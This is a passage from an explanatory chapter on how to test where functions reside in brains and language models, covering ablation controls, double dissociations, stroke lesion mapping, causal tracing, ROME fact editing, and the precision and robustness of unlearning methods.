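If removing the entity cell impaired the model only on the open question, the cell would be another task-specific component. If it impaired the model on all three tasks, the researchers could restore the normal activations of one task's mask while keeping the entity cell off. The hypothesis predicts that the model would then recover its answer in that task but still fail in the other two.

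## Testing a location by damage or ablation

A contrast shows where activity differs between two conditions, but a location can respond to the Eiffel Tower without being needed for any task. To find out whether a task needs the location, researchers have to see how performance changes when it stops working. In people they mostly rely on strokes and injuries, which damage whatever tissue they reach, whereas in a language model they can remove exactly the units they choose.

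### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

An intervention can support three different claims about a location, and each needs its own control.

| Claim | Intervention | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary: the task needs the location | Remove it and see whether performance falls | Removing as many random units, or as many low-scoring ones, should do less harm |
| Sufficient: the location is enough for the task | Keep or restore only this location and see whether performance returns | Restoring as many random units should not bring performance back |
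| Specific: the location serves this task and not everything | Remove it and test other tasks | Performance on the other tasks should hold up |

Removing random units shows how much performance drops when the model loses any 1% of its units. A random sample will include a few selective units by chance, so some researchers also remove units that scored low on the contrast.

A component can be necessary without being sufficient. If a model loses the component that recognises the tower's name, it can't say which city the tower is in, but that component alone can't answer the question either. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that most ablation studies test only necessity. They look instead for a task's circuit, the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that can still do the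 task when everything outside the set receives activations from a different prompt. They score each circuit with the recovery formula from activation patching, replacing the patched result with the circuit's, and accept only circuits that score at least 85%.

One study found circuits for ten tasks in each of five models. The median overlap between the circuits for two tasks was only 0.11 (the Jaccard coefficient, counting connections). However, circuits for grammar and word meaning did one another's tasks better than they did tasks such as recalling a capital or keeping track of objects in boxes. So two circuits can share few connections and still do each other's tasks to some extent.

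### What a double dissociation shows

The usual way to test specificity is to damage two sites and measure two tasks. The accuracies below are invented.

| Damaged site | Recognising the tower | Picturing the tower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| A | 50% | 88% |
| B | 87% | 55% |
| Random tissue or units | 89% | 88% |

The row for site A is a single dissociation, since damage there impairs one task but not the other. This could happen just because recognising the tower is harder, so that any damage affects it first. The opposite pattern at site B rules this out. Together the two rows make a double dissociation, and the interaction is (88 − 50) + (87 − 55) = 70 percentage points.

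A positive interaction does not show that each ablation mainly harms its own concept. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) removed neurons selective for Chinese or for English from 17 language models. The interaction between the language ablated and the language tested was significantly positive in all 17. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but in 12 models removing the English neurons did not detectably hurt English more than Chinese. In those 12, the strong effect of removing the Chinese neurons made the interaction positive. The asymmetry reversed with another method of scoring neurons.

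Even a complete double dissociation does not prove that two tasks have nothing in common. Suppose recognising the tower uses A, which groups lines into a shape, and then C, which represents the object. Picturing the tower uses B, which retrieves its appearance from memory, and then C. Damaging A alone or B alone will produce the pattern in the table above, although both tasks depend on C. The result shows only that each task depends on something the other can do without. Finding the shared part would require damaging C.

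Ablating parts of a language model can produce a version of the double dissociation between Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with broken grammar, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for ablations that would reproduce each impairment in 11 models on two tasks. It found Broca-like output in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and task, and Wernicke-like output in 17. Because a classifier that recognised the impairments guided the search, the result shows that such ablations exist in most of these models, but not that a contrast between conditions would have found the same units.

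### Losing recognition and keeping imagery

Visual agnosia is a failure to recognise objects by sight that results from damage to the visual cortex and is not explained by poor eyesight. Behrmann and colleagues studied a patient, C.K., who could not recognise many ordinary objects by sight after a head injury. He could still imagine what they looked like, and he drew objects from memory in detail but later failed to recognise his own drawings.

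C.K. is evidence that imagery doesn't require everything that recognition requires. But he is not typical. *Making Memories* notes that most people with agnosia have clear impairments of both perception and visual memory, and that only some keep their stored knowledge of objects they can't recognise. Losing both is hard to interpret because one large injury can destroy two separate sites, so researchers can learn more from one patient with a clean dissociation than from many without one.

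The separation between perception and memory may also fade with time. Another patient with profound agnosia, H.J.A., became slightly worse over the years at drawing objects from memory. *Making Memories* suggests that visual memories may gradually decline when perception no longer refreshes them. A test soon after the injury could therefore make memory look more independent of perception than it is.

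The reverse pattern would be a person who recognises the tower in a photograph but can't picture it. *Unconscious Imagination and the Mental Imagery Debate* reports that people can lose visual imagery while the primary visual cortex (V1) is intact, and that damage to the occipital lobe, which contains V1, usually leaves imagery unimpaired. Intact V1 is weaker evidence for the reverse pattern than intact recognition would be, because recognition also depends on later areas. To complete the double dissociation, researchers need patients who do well on recognition tests and badly on matched imagery tests.

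Damage can also change imagery without abolishing it. The same review describes a patient who was blind in half of the visual field but had no difficulty imagining things. People normally respond more slowly to things at the edge of their vision, and they showed the same delay for imagined things, but the patient did not. Testing only whether the patient could form an image would have missed this difference.

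Transcranial magnetic stimulation briefly disrupts a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull. According to *Object Recognition in Mental Representations*, such experiments support the view that perception and imagery overlap, including in early visual areas. But stroke patients seem to manage without those areas, possibly because they have weeks or years to adapt, whereas a magnetic pulse leaves no time to do so.

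This is consistent with the finding by Wadia and colleagues that about 40% of object neurons became active again during imagery. Those neurons could correspond to C in the example above. A patient like C.K. might have lost an earlier stage that carries signals from the eyes to these neurons, while memory could still activate them. Nobody recorded single neurons in C.K., so this explanation remains untested. Imaging alone would have shown the overlap and given no reason to suspect that an injury could impair one ability and spare the other.

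### Strokes and memory for scenes

Single patients can show that a dissociation is possible, but researchers need groups to find which tissue matters. *Brain substrates of visual scene memory* (Ben-Zvi Feldman, Soroker and Levy, 2025) tested 93 people a few weeks or months after a first stroke, 54 with damage to the right side of the brain and 39 to the left. The patients saw four drawings of family life for 10 seconds each, then recalled who was in each drawing, which quarter of the page each person was in, and what that person was doing. Most recalled the drawings again half an hour later.

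The researchers compared each patient with ten healthy people of similar age. They then used voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping, which works like a contrast in reverse. For each voxel, it divides the patients into those with damage there and those without, and tests whether those with damage remember less. The researchers left out voxels damaged in fewer than 10% of the patients with damage on that side of the brain, because those voxels had too few damaged cases for a comparison.

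| Side of the stroke | Where damage went with poor recall | How specific the effects were |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Middle and upper temporal lobe, and the lower parietal lobe beside it | Many voxels affected only one element, such as location |
| Left | Underside of the temporal and occipital lobes, and the medial temporal lobe, including the hippocampus | The same voxels often affected both location and action |

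On the right side, the effects on remembering people and locations remained significant after correction for the number of voxels, but the effect on the total score did not. On the left side, the effect on the total score remained significant after correction only in the delayed test.

The difference between the two sides may also be exaggerated. Patients with severe language problems could not take part, which excluded many people with large strokes in the left temporal and parietal lobes. The right-sided strokes were larger on average (75 cubic centimetres against 28), and the analysis did not correct for size. A stroke also tends to destroy neighbouring voxels together, because one artery supplies many of them, so an irrelevant voxel can look important if it is usually destroyed along with a relevant one.

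At the level of regions, the lesion results agree fairly well with imaging. The right temporo-parietal areas belong to a network that is active when people recollect many kinds of events. The left-sided areas include the parahippocampal and fusiform gyri, which imaging links to seeing and recalling scenes and objects. The lesion study adds evidence that recall depends on some of these areas rather than merely activating them.

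Damage to lower areas on the left also impaired memory for location, which fits less well with the idea that the lower visual pathway handles what things are and the upper one where they are. Ben-Zvi Feldman and colleagues think the choice of contrast may explain the conflict. Some older PET experiments subtracted memory for location from memory for identity, which removes any activity the two share. When researchers compared each task with a separate baseline, both pathways were active in both tasks.

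However, the study can't show whether seeing and recalling a scene use the same brain location, because it tested recall but had no matching test of how well people perceived the drawings. Someone with damage to visual cortex might remember a picnic scene badly because they never saw it properly. Stroke lesions are also far too large to test the forward shift of a few millimetres that Steel and colleagues found between seeing and recalling places.

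### Removing a model's language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on ten language models. They took the units whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to non-words, set their activations to zero, and tested the models on two sets of grammar questions and a broader set of language tasks. As a control, they did the same with three random samples of the same size from the rest of the model's units.

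Removing only 0.125% of a model's units, all of them language units, caused a large drop in performance, with an effect size of 0.8 (the difference in average performance divided by its standard deviation). Removing random units instead gave an effect size of 0.1. When 1% were removed, some models could no longer write coherently. Mistral-7B still continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing 1% of its units at random, but it repeated the word "fool" when its language units were removed.

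This is good evidence that the selected units matter more than average units, but the random control doesn't test whether they serve language in particular. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that the usual test from neurology, in which a patient loses language but can still do arithmetic, isn't available in a text-only model. If the model can't understand sentences, it will fail at anything presented in sentences.

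Among the language tasks, the models lost much more of their ability to judge whether a sentence was acceptable, or whether a review was positive, than of their ability to draw certain inferences from a text. In the comparison of 46 tasks described earlier, removing the neurons most selective for a language task barely affected other domains. So some ablations of this kind can be fairly specific, even though all the tasks are presented as text.

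Hanna and colleagues doubt that the units form a language network. Language models contain a few outlier neurons whose activations can be 20 times larger than those of others in the same layer, and even rounding these values can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activation is likely to select these neurons, and that removing them would harm all of the model's abilities.

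The objection is weaker against a t-test than against a raw difference. If all of a unit's activations become 20 times larger, the difference between its two averages and the standard error of that difference also become 20 times larger. The t-value stays the same, so large activations alone can't get a unit selected. But an outlier could still respond reliably to sentences, and removing it would then do the damage that Hanna and colleagues describe. Researchers could check this by counting the outliers among the selected units and choosing random controls with equally large activations.

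### Units for social reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues got much less consistent results when they tried the same approach for hard arithmetic and theory of mind. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Only three of ten models showed the expected pattern for arithmetic, and four showed it for theory of mind.

Jamaa and colleagues then ran both localizers on their 16 language and vision-language models, using the same contrasts. One compared 10 false-belief stories with 10 stories about outdated photographs, and the other compared hard sums with easy ones. They set 1% of units to zero, choosing the highest-scoring units, the lowest-scoring units or a random set (drawn 15 times), and gave the models three tests of false belief and three of mathematics.

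Removing the highest-scoring units did not cause a significantly larger drop in performance than the controls did. On one of the mathematics tests, removing the lowest-scoring units did significantly more harm than removing the highest-scoring or random ones. On all three false-belief tests, which measure theory of mind, removing the mathematics units did more harm than removing the theory-of-mind units.

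Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the stimulus sets were too small and narrow, and a calculation supports them on size. With 10 stories in each condition, even if no unit distinguished the two kinds of story, noise would give the top 1% of units t-values above about 2.6, an apparent difference of at least 1.1 standard deviations. With 100 stories in each condition, that threshold falls to about 0.3 standard deviations, so units with a real preference would stand out much better.

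Their second explanation is that they looked only at the output of each whole layer and may have missed relevant computations within it. That is possible, but AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same kind of unit for language and found large effects, so this explanation requires the choice of unit to matter more for reasoning than for language.

The lowest-scoring units may also be a poor control. If "lowest" means the most negative contrast score, these units respond reliably more to easy sums than to hard ones, so performance on a mathematics test may well depend on them. Units with scores near zero would be a better control.

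Ablating the mathematics units also hurt performance on false-belief tests. This may be because the arithmetic contrast picked units that matter for many tasks, perhaps for following a long question. Testing the ablated model on ordinary text, unrelated to either ability, would help show whether this is so. Either way, these localizers did not find units specific to social reasoning.

### A larger set of stories

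In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach to test whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words). They used GPT-5 to write 1,400 stories and questions, 100 for each condition, based on material previously used to identify theory-of-mind regions in people.

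Some control items closely matched their target items. In one pair, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns her offer into 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he will have. The story is identical, so a difference in activity must come from the question.

The researchers made eight localizers from this material and applied them to 20 models. They set to zero only the units that passed a corrected significance test, up to 1% of the model. For the control ablation, they chose the same number of units with scores closest to zero, which avoids the problem with the lowest-scoring units. The table gives the average drops across all models and localizers, with 95% intervals, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model.

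| Ability tested | Drop after removing theory-of-mind units | How much larger than the drop from control units |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatic reasoning | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| General language | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | – |

Ablating the selected units harmed both kinds of social task more than ablating the controls did, so Jamaa and colleagues' failure to find an advantage doesn't hold for every localizer. But the advantage is small. Subtracting the second column from the first shows that ablating the controls caused a drop of about 0.19 in theory of mind, roughly three-quarters of the drop from ablating the selected units. On the usual log-odds scale, a model that started at 60% accuracy would lose about 6 percentage points without the selected units and between 4 and 5 without the controls.

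The specificity of the effect is even less certain. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no reliable drop in general language, but the interval includes a drop as large as the one in theory of mind. They also found no reliable difference when they compared pragmatic reasoning directly with general language. Removing the units tended to make the models worse at tracking where objects were, too. Stories about false beliefs often involve objects that somebody has moved, so the units might serve this simpler ability.

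Only three of the eight localizers selected units whose ablation reduced performance on both theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning more than their controls did, and one of the three did so only marginally. Oddly, the localizer based on communication, which seems closest to pragmatic reasoning, was not one of the three. The paper describes its evidence for shared units as "suggestive", which seems about right.

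The larger set of stories may not explain the better result, because Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the models, the control units, the tests and the way they scored answers. They could isolate the effect of the number of stories by selecting units again with 10 of their own stories per condition and leaving everything else the same.

### When ablation misleads

**Redundancy.** A location that contributes to a task can seem unnecessary if another location does the same job. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 0 without two neurons that each add 3 to it, and the logit for "Rome" is 2. Removing either neuron leaves "Paris" ahead by 3 to 2, so neither looks important. Removing both makes the model answer "Rome".

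*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found this in a small language model with units that distinguished grammatical words from content words. Removing one such unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, or about a tenth of one per cent of a word's probability. The paper concludes that researchers should remove the direction that represents a feature, which takes the feature out of every unit that carries it. They can also remove units in growing groups and check whether removing a group does more damage than the total from removing each member separately.

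Some networks are less redundant. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time. In networks of 1,300 units trained on Italian, removing the three most important units reduced accuracy on gender agreement in difficult sentences almost to chance.

**Compensation.** Later layers may behave differently when an earlier component is missing. If an attention head normally adds 4 to the logit for "Paris", and a later head raises its contribution from 1 to 3.5 when the first is removed, the logit falls by only 1.5. The first head then looks much less important than it normally is. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) cites this kind of self-repair in explaining its ablation results.

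Researchers can detect compensation by recording the later components before and after the ablation. They can also hold those components at their normal activations while removing the first head, which in this example would reveal the full drop of 4. No such check exists for a person recovering from a stroke. Testing patients soon after the injury helps, but in Ben-Zvi Feldman and colleagues' study, many months sometimes passed between a patient's brain scan and memory test.

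**General damage.** An ablation can impair one task because it damages the model generally. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found that removing a core shared by several languages disrupted the models in all those languages, while removing the parts specific to one language caused smaller and more selective losses. A researcher who removed only the core and tested only French could have mistaken it for a French network.

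The basic check for specificity is to test the damaged model on unrelated tasks and ordinary text. A stricter check is to remove random units from another copy of the model until it predicts ordinary text as badly as the model without the selected units, then compare the two on the task of interest. If the selected units are specific to that task, the model without them should do worse on it.

**Activations outside the normal range.** Zero is not a neutral value for most units. Suppose a unit's activation averages 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5, whatever the prompt. The unit carries almost no information about the Eiffel Tower, but setting it to zero moves it by 20 standard deviations. Later layers would then receive an input unlike anything in training, and this would cause the damage rather than the loss of information.

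Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average, here 10, so it would do almost no harm to the model in this example. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* used mean ablation as a check. In that study, setting the top 1% of units for a grammatical phenomenon to zero lowered performance by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. Units that were more consistent between the two halves of the data did not have larger effects, which is a reason not to treat a repeatable map as evidence of importance.

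Replacing a unit's activation with its average can also give a value that never occurs, such as 10 for a unit that is normally either 0 or 20. Hanna and colleagues therefore prefer activation patching, which copies values that the model produces on another input. If copying the selected units' activations from a sentence about the Colosseum makes the model answer "Rome", the units carry information that the model uses to choose the city. A wrong answer after zeroing might only mean that zeroing broke the model.

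## Choosing where to edit a model

An engineer who wants a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome has to decide which weights to change. The obvious plan is to find where the model stores the tower's city and edit it there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did much to establish this plan by introducing a method for locating facts, causal tracing, together with a method for changing them, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME. (The name has nothing to do with the city.)

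### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts the name with noise. To trace the tower's city, the researcher runs the model three times. The probabilities in this example are invented.

1. Clean run. The prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80. The researcher saves the activity at every layer and token.
2. Corrupted run. The researcher adds random noise to the tokens of "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The probability of "Paris" falls to 0.05.
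3. Restored run. The researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back the clean activity at one layer and one token. With layer 15 restored at the last token of the name, the probability rises to 0.35.

The score for that location is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Paris) in the restored run − P(Paris) in the corrupted run = 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30

The noise removed 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, so this one location recovers 40% of the loss. Repeating the third run for every layer and token gives a map of how much each location recovers.

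Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. At the name, the MLPs had much larger effects than attention (a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6).

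A strong effect at the name could mean that the model has already retrieved "Paris" by that layer, or that the activity only identifies the tower and later layers retrieve the city. To distinguish these possibilities, Meng and colleagues restored a layer while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. The lowest layers lost their effect, while higher layers kept most of theirs. So restoring a low layer had helped only because middle-layer MLPs could then use what it supplied. They propose that these MLPs take in a subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

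### The ROME edit

ROME changes one weight matrix in one MLP. The matrix, W, holds the vectors that the MLP's neurons write to the stream, so the MLP's output is W × k, where k is the list of their activations. Meng and colleagues treat this as a lookup table, with k as the key and the output as the value. The edit takes three steps:

1. Find the tower's key. The researcher puts the name after 50 short, random pieces of text, records the activations at its last token and averages them. The result is k\*.
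2. Find a new value. An optimiser searches for a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower stays a tower.
3. Change the matrix so that the tower's key produces the new value:

new W = W + (v\* − W k\*) × (C⁻¹ k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The first bracket is the gap between the new value and the old one. C records how strongly neurons are active, alone and together, in ordinary text from Wikipedia. The update is "rank-one" because it adds multiples of a single vector, in proportion to how well a key matches a single pattern. For any key k, the output moves by this fraction of the gap:

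fraction = (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The tower's own key gives a fraction of 1, so its output becomes exactly v\*. Suppose the layer has two neurons, C makes no difference, and the tower's key is (3, 4). A landmark with the key (4, −3) gives (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so its output doesn't change. One with the key (4, 3) gives (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, so its output gets nearly the whole change. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves far more room for keys to point in different directions, and C is meant to reduce the damage to the outputs for common keys.

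ROME's edits worked well on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset built to test such edits. They made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects (the Louvre, say, if the edit moved the Eiffel Tower), the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the original prompts, but the true answer was still more probable in only 40.4% of the neighbouring cases.

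Meng and colleagues then tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the name in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found its strongest effects. This seemed to confirm that tracing shows where to edit, but both results were averages over many facts. If most facts trace to the middle layers, and edits to any fact work best there, the averages will match even if a fact that traces to layer 20 is just as easy to change at layer 6.

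### Comparing trace and edit for each fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison one fact at a time. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. They traced many of these facts to layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit (layers 4 to 9).

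For each fact, they traced the MLPs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and then edited the fact at nine different layers. They measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P(Rome) after the edit − P(Rome) before) / (1 − P(Rome) before)

An edit that raised the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.90 would score 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong effect at layer 6 should be easier to change at layer 6 than a fact with a weak one. The correlation there was −0.13, slightly in the wrong direction, and it was near zero in most other layers. A regression over all the layers gave the same answer:

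| What the regression used | Share of the variation in rewrite score it explained |
|---|---|
| The layer edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the researchers knew which layer had been edited, the trace added 0.1 percentage points.

This result calls for some caution because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The edit's success therefore varied very little between facts, which left little for any measure to predict. This ceiling can't fully explain the result, though, because Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, another dataset, or a localisation method that sets activations to zero. They also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, where the layer explained much less of the variation (58.5% on average), leaving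 more that the trace could have explained.

Those experiments used ROME, MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers), and fine-tuning of one layer or five. With the tower, the five kinds of edit would look like this:

| Edit | Prompt | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Make "Rome" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | The same | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely |
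| Fact erasure | The same | Make "Paris" less likely |
| Fact amplification | The same | Make "Paris" more likely |
| Fact forcing | The same, with noise added to the name | Make "Paris" more likely |

Adding the trace explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. It helped most consistently in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about 3%, compared with about 1.5% elsewhere. A link is least surprising there because fact forcing copies the conditions of causal tracing, including the noise. But there is no practical need to make a model answer correctly when its input is scrambled, and even in this case Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

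Tracing is still somewhat useful for editing because it identified the last token of the name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But it did not identify which layer to edit for a particular fact.

### How an edit can work away from the fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. Suppose the MLPs in layers 16 to 18 each add 2 to the logit for "Paris". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the logit for "Rome" will outweigh their combined 6, although the weights behind "Paris" are unchanged. On this view, tracing finds where information about the Eiffel Tower passes during a run, while editing needs a place where changing the weights will alter the answer, and there may be many such places.

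The two groups disagree about how surprising it is that an edit works equally well at so many depths. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact, partly because of evidence that swapping the order of layers changes a transformer's behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues leave the question open, but cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, which would make the result odd.

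*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a rank-one edit is roughly equivalent to changing a layer's activity along a single direction. Such a change can have a strong effect even when the layer normally plays no part in the task.

Editing a layer's activity along one direction can change a model's answer even when replacing the whole activity would not. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the answer, but it is 0 for both landmarks, so the layer does nothing to distinguish their cities. A researcher takes the tower's activity, (1, 0), and replaces its value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the Colosseum's value. The result is (0, −1). The second coordinate has changed, so the answer can change too. Copying the Colosseum's whole activity, (−1, 0), would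 have left the second coordinate at 0 and the answer unchanged.

The same thing happened in experiments on factual recall. Patches along a single direction pushed the model strongly towards a false answer, but the effect disappeared when the researchers patched the whole MLP activation. The researchers expect directions like this in every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along. Rank-one edits should then be possible in all those layers, whether or not the layers recall the fact. If so, a successful ROME edit at layer 6 is poor evidence that the layer held "Paris".

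### Editing at random sites

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the reverse inference, that if an edit at a chosen location changes a behaviour, this supports the claim that the behaviour is located there. They studied truthfulness rather than a single fact, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

An earlier method picked the 16 heads in which a simple classifier could best tell true answers from false ones. It then added a fixed vector to each head's output, based on the average difference between true and false answers. Wang and Veitch compared this with the same edit at 16 random sets of 16 heads. The edit worked clearly better at the chosen heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. A researcher who stopped there could easily have concluded that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

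But the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edit, so the edit may have been poor at other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The trained edit at the chosen heads made the model's answers about as truthful and informative as training across all the layers did, but training at random heads often worked just as well.

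They then tried 24 single heads, drawn at random. Five of them worked as well as training across all the layers, although the classifier had not been especially accurate in any of the five. If the sample is typical, roughly 200 of the model's heads would work equally well. The originally chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may be linked to how the model ranks fixed answers.

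This is one behaviour in one fairly old model, and truthfulness is a much broader target than the location of a tower. Even so, an optimiser with enough freedom can make many parts of the model produce "Rome", so an engineer who edits only the traced layer and succeeds has learned very little about that layer. They need to compare the result with an edit elsewhere in the model, using the same optimiser and the same number of weights.

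### When location does help

All these experiments measured whether the model's answers changed. The location of an edit may matter more for whether the old information remains in the model, where someone could recover it by asking differently or by training the model a little more.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) compares several ways of choosing which weights to edit in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. It divides recall into a lookup stage, where MLPs add facts about a subject to the residual stream, and an extraction stage, where other components turn one of those facts into the answer. Methods such as causal tracing score a component only by its effect on the final answer, so they may favour extraction components. Editing those components could stop the model from answering "Paris" while leaving "Paris" in the stream for other components to use.

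They found the lookup stage for athletes and their sports by training a classifier on each layer's activity and choosing the layers where accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, they first found the components that affected the answer directly, then the MLPs that affected it most through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected weights, and selected the same number of weights for the lookup, tracing and random methods.

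Edits to the lookup MLPs held up better than the others on multiple-choice questions. They also resisted relearning, which the researchers tested by retraining the edited model on half of the original facts and checking whether the other half came back. Edits based on causal tracing often performed the same as or worse than updating the whole model. So Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing but found another kind of localisation that improved editing.

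Neither group could check a location against the truth, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location in advance. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and randomly assigned each group its own 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight.

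They then asked several methods to remove the details of three groups and keep the other three. To score precision, they took the probability that a weight holding the unwanted details would show more sign of the edit than a weight that didn't. Chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the method that forgot best in ordinary use, SimNPO, scored only 0.515. None of the existing methods was precise, including AlphaEdit, which descends from ROME. A simple method that was told the right weights scored 0.915 and forgot about as well as SimNPO. (Its precision was guaranteed, since it could change nothing else.)

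To compare the methods under attack, the researchers trained each edited model on other people's details, then asked it up to 200 times for each forgotten address. The attack recovered many addresses from the models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, another method that selects weights before changing them. It recovered fewer with SimNPO, and the fewest with the method that targeted the right weights. For phone numbers and driving licences, SimNPO was just as resistant as that method.

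This is good evidence that knowing the correct location would help to erase information permanently, but weaker evidence that engineers can find it, since every method that had to search for the weights missed them. Boglioni and colleagues also accept that facts in normally trained models may be less confined, in which case there might be no small set of weights to find.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests why localisation may help in some studies and not in others. It notes that many papers on editing and unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) report much better results at located sites than at random ones, which conflicts with its own results for other kinds of training. To explain this conflict, it compared unlearning biological facts with unlearning a copying skill. The facts depended mostly on MLPs, whose role changed little as the weights changed. The skill depended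 mostly on attention, and the components behind it shifted so much during training that the locations found beforehand were soon inaccurate.

That explanation fits the failure with truthfulness, where Wang and Veitch edited attention heads, and the success with lookup MLPs. It doesn't explain why Hase and colleagues found no benefit for facts in MLPs. The localisation method and the test of success probably matter too. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes a sensible middle position for unlearning. It treats a location as one input when choosing which weights to edit, and examines whether that choice should change later.

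### What an edit can leave unchanged

Suppose the edit makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". If the tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy, the signs around it are in Italian and it isn't near the Seine. Cohen and colleagues called such consequences ripple effects in 2024 and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test them. A model can state the edited fact and still contradict it when asked about related facts.

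One reason is that models store facts in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may therefore still name it as the most famous landmark in Paris. They also warn that an edited model will guess plausible new details without evidence. It might invent a Roman architect for the tower.

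Multi-step questions cause a different problem. ROME computes its key from the words "Eiffel Tower", but that phrase doesn't appear if someone asks which city contains the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair. The model has to identify the tower, perhaps at another token and in a layer after the edited one. Unless something close to the tower's key appears in the edited layer, the edit has no effect and the model can still answer "Paris". MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions about edited facts, finds edits that fail to carry through in this way.

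The form of the question also matters, even when the question names the tower. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) built a benchmark called ORT to measure this. They made models forget facts about 200 famous people, then asked for the facts in four forms. The table shows how far the probability of the right answer fell in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as a percentage of its original value.

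| Method | Open question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Answer spelled out letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58.1% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 19.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5% | 49.0% | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| Concept redirection | 71.5% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 28.7% |

Rejection tuning, which uses open questions to train the model to say that it doesn't know, barely affected multiple choice. Gradient ascent trains the model to make ordinary text about the person less likely. It worked on both question forms that require the answer's usual words, but much less well when the answer was a letter such as "B" or a string of single characters. Ye and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress particular words more than the knowledge behind them.

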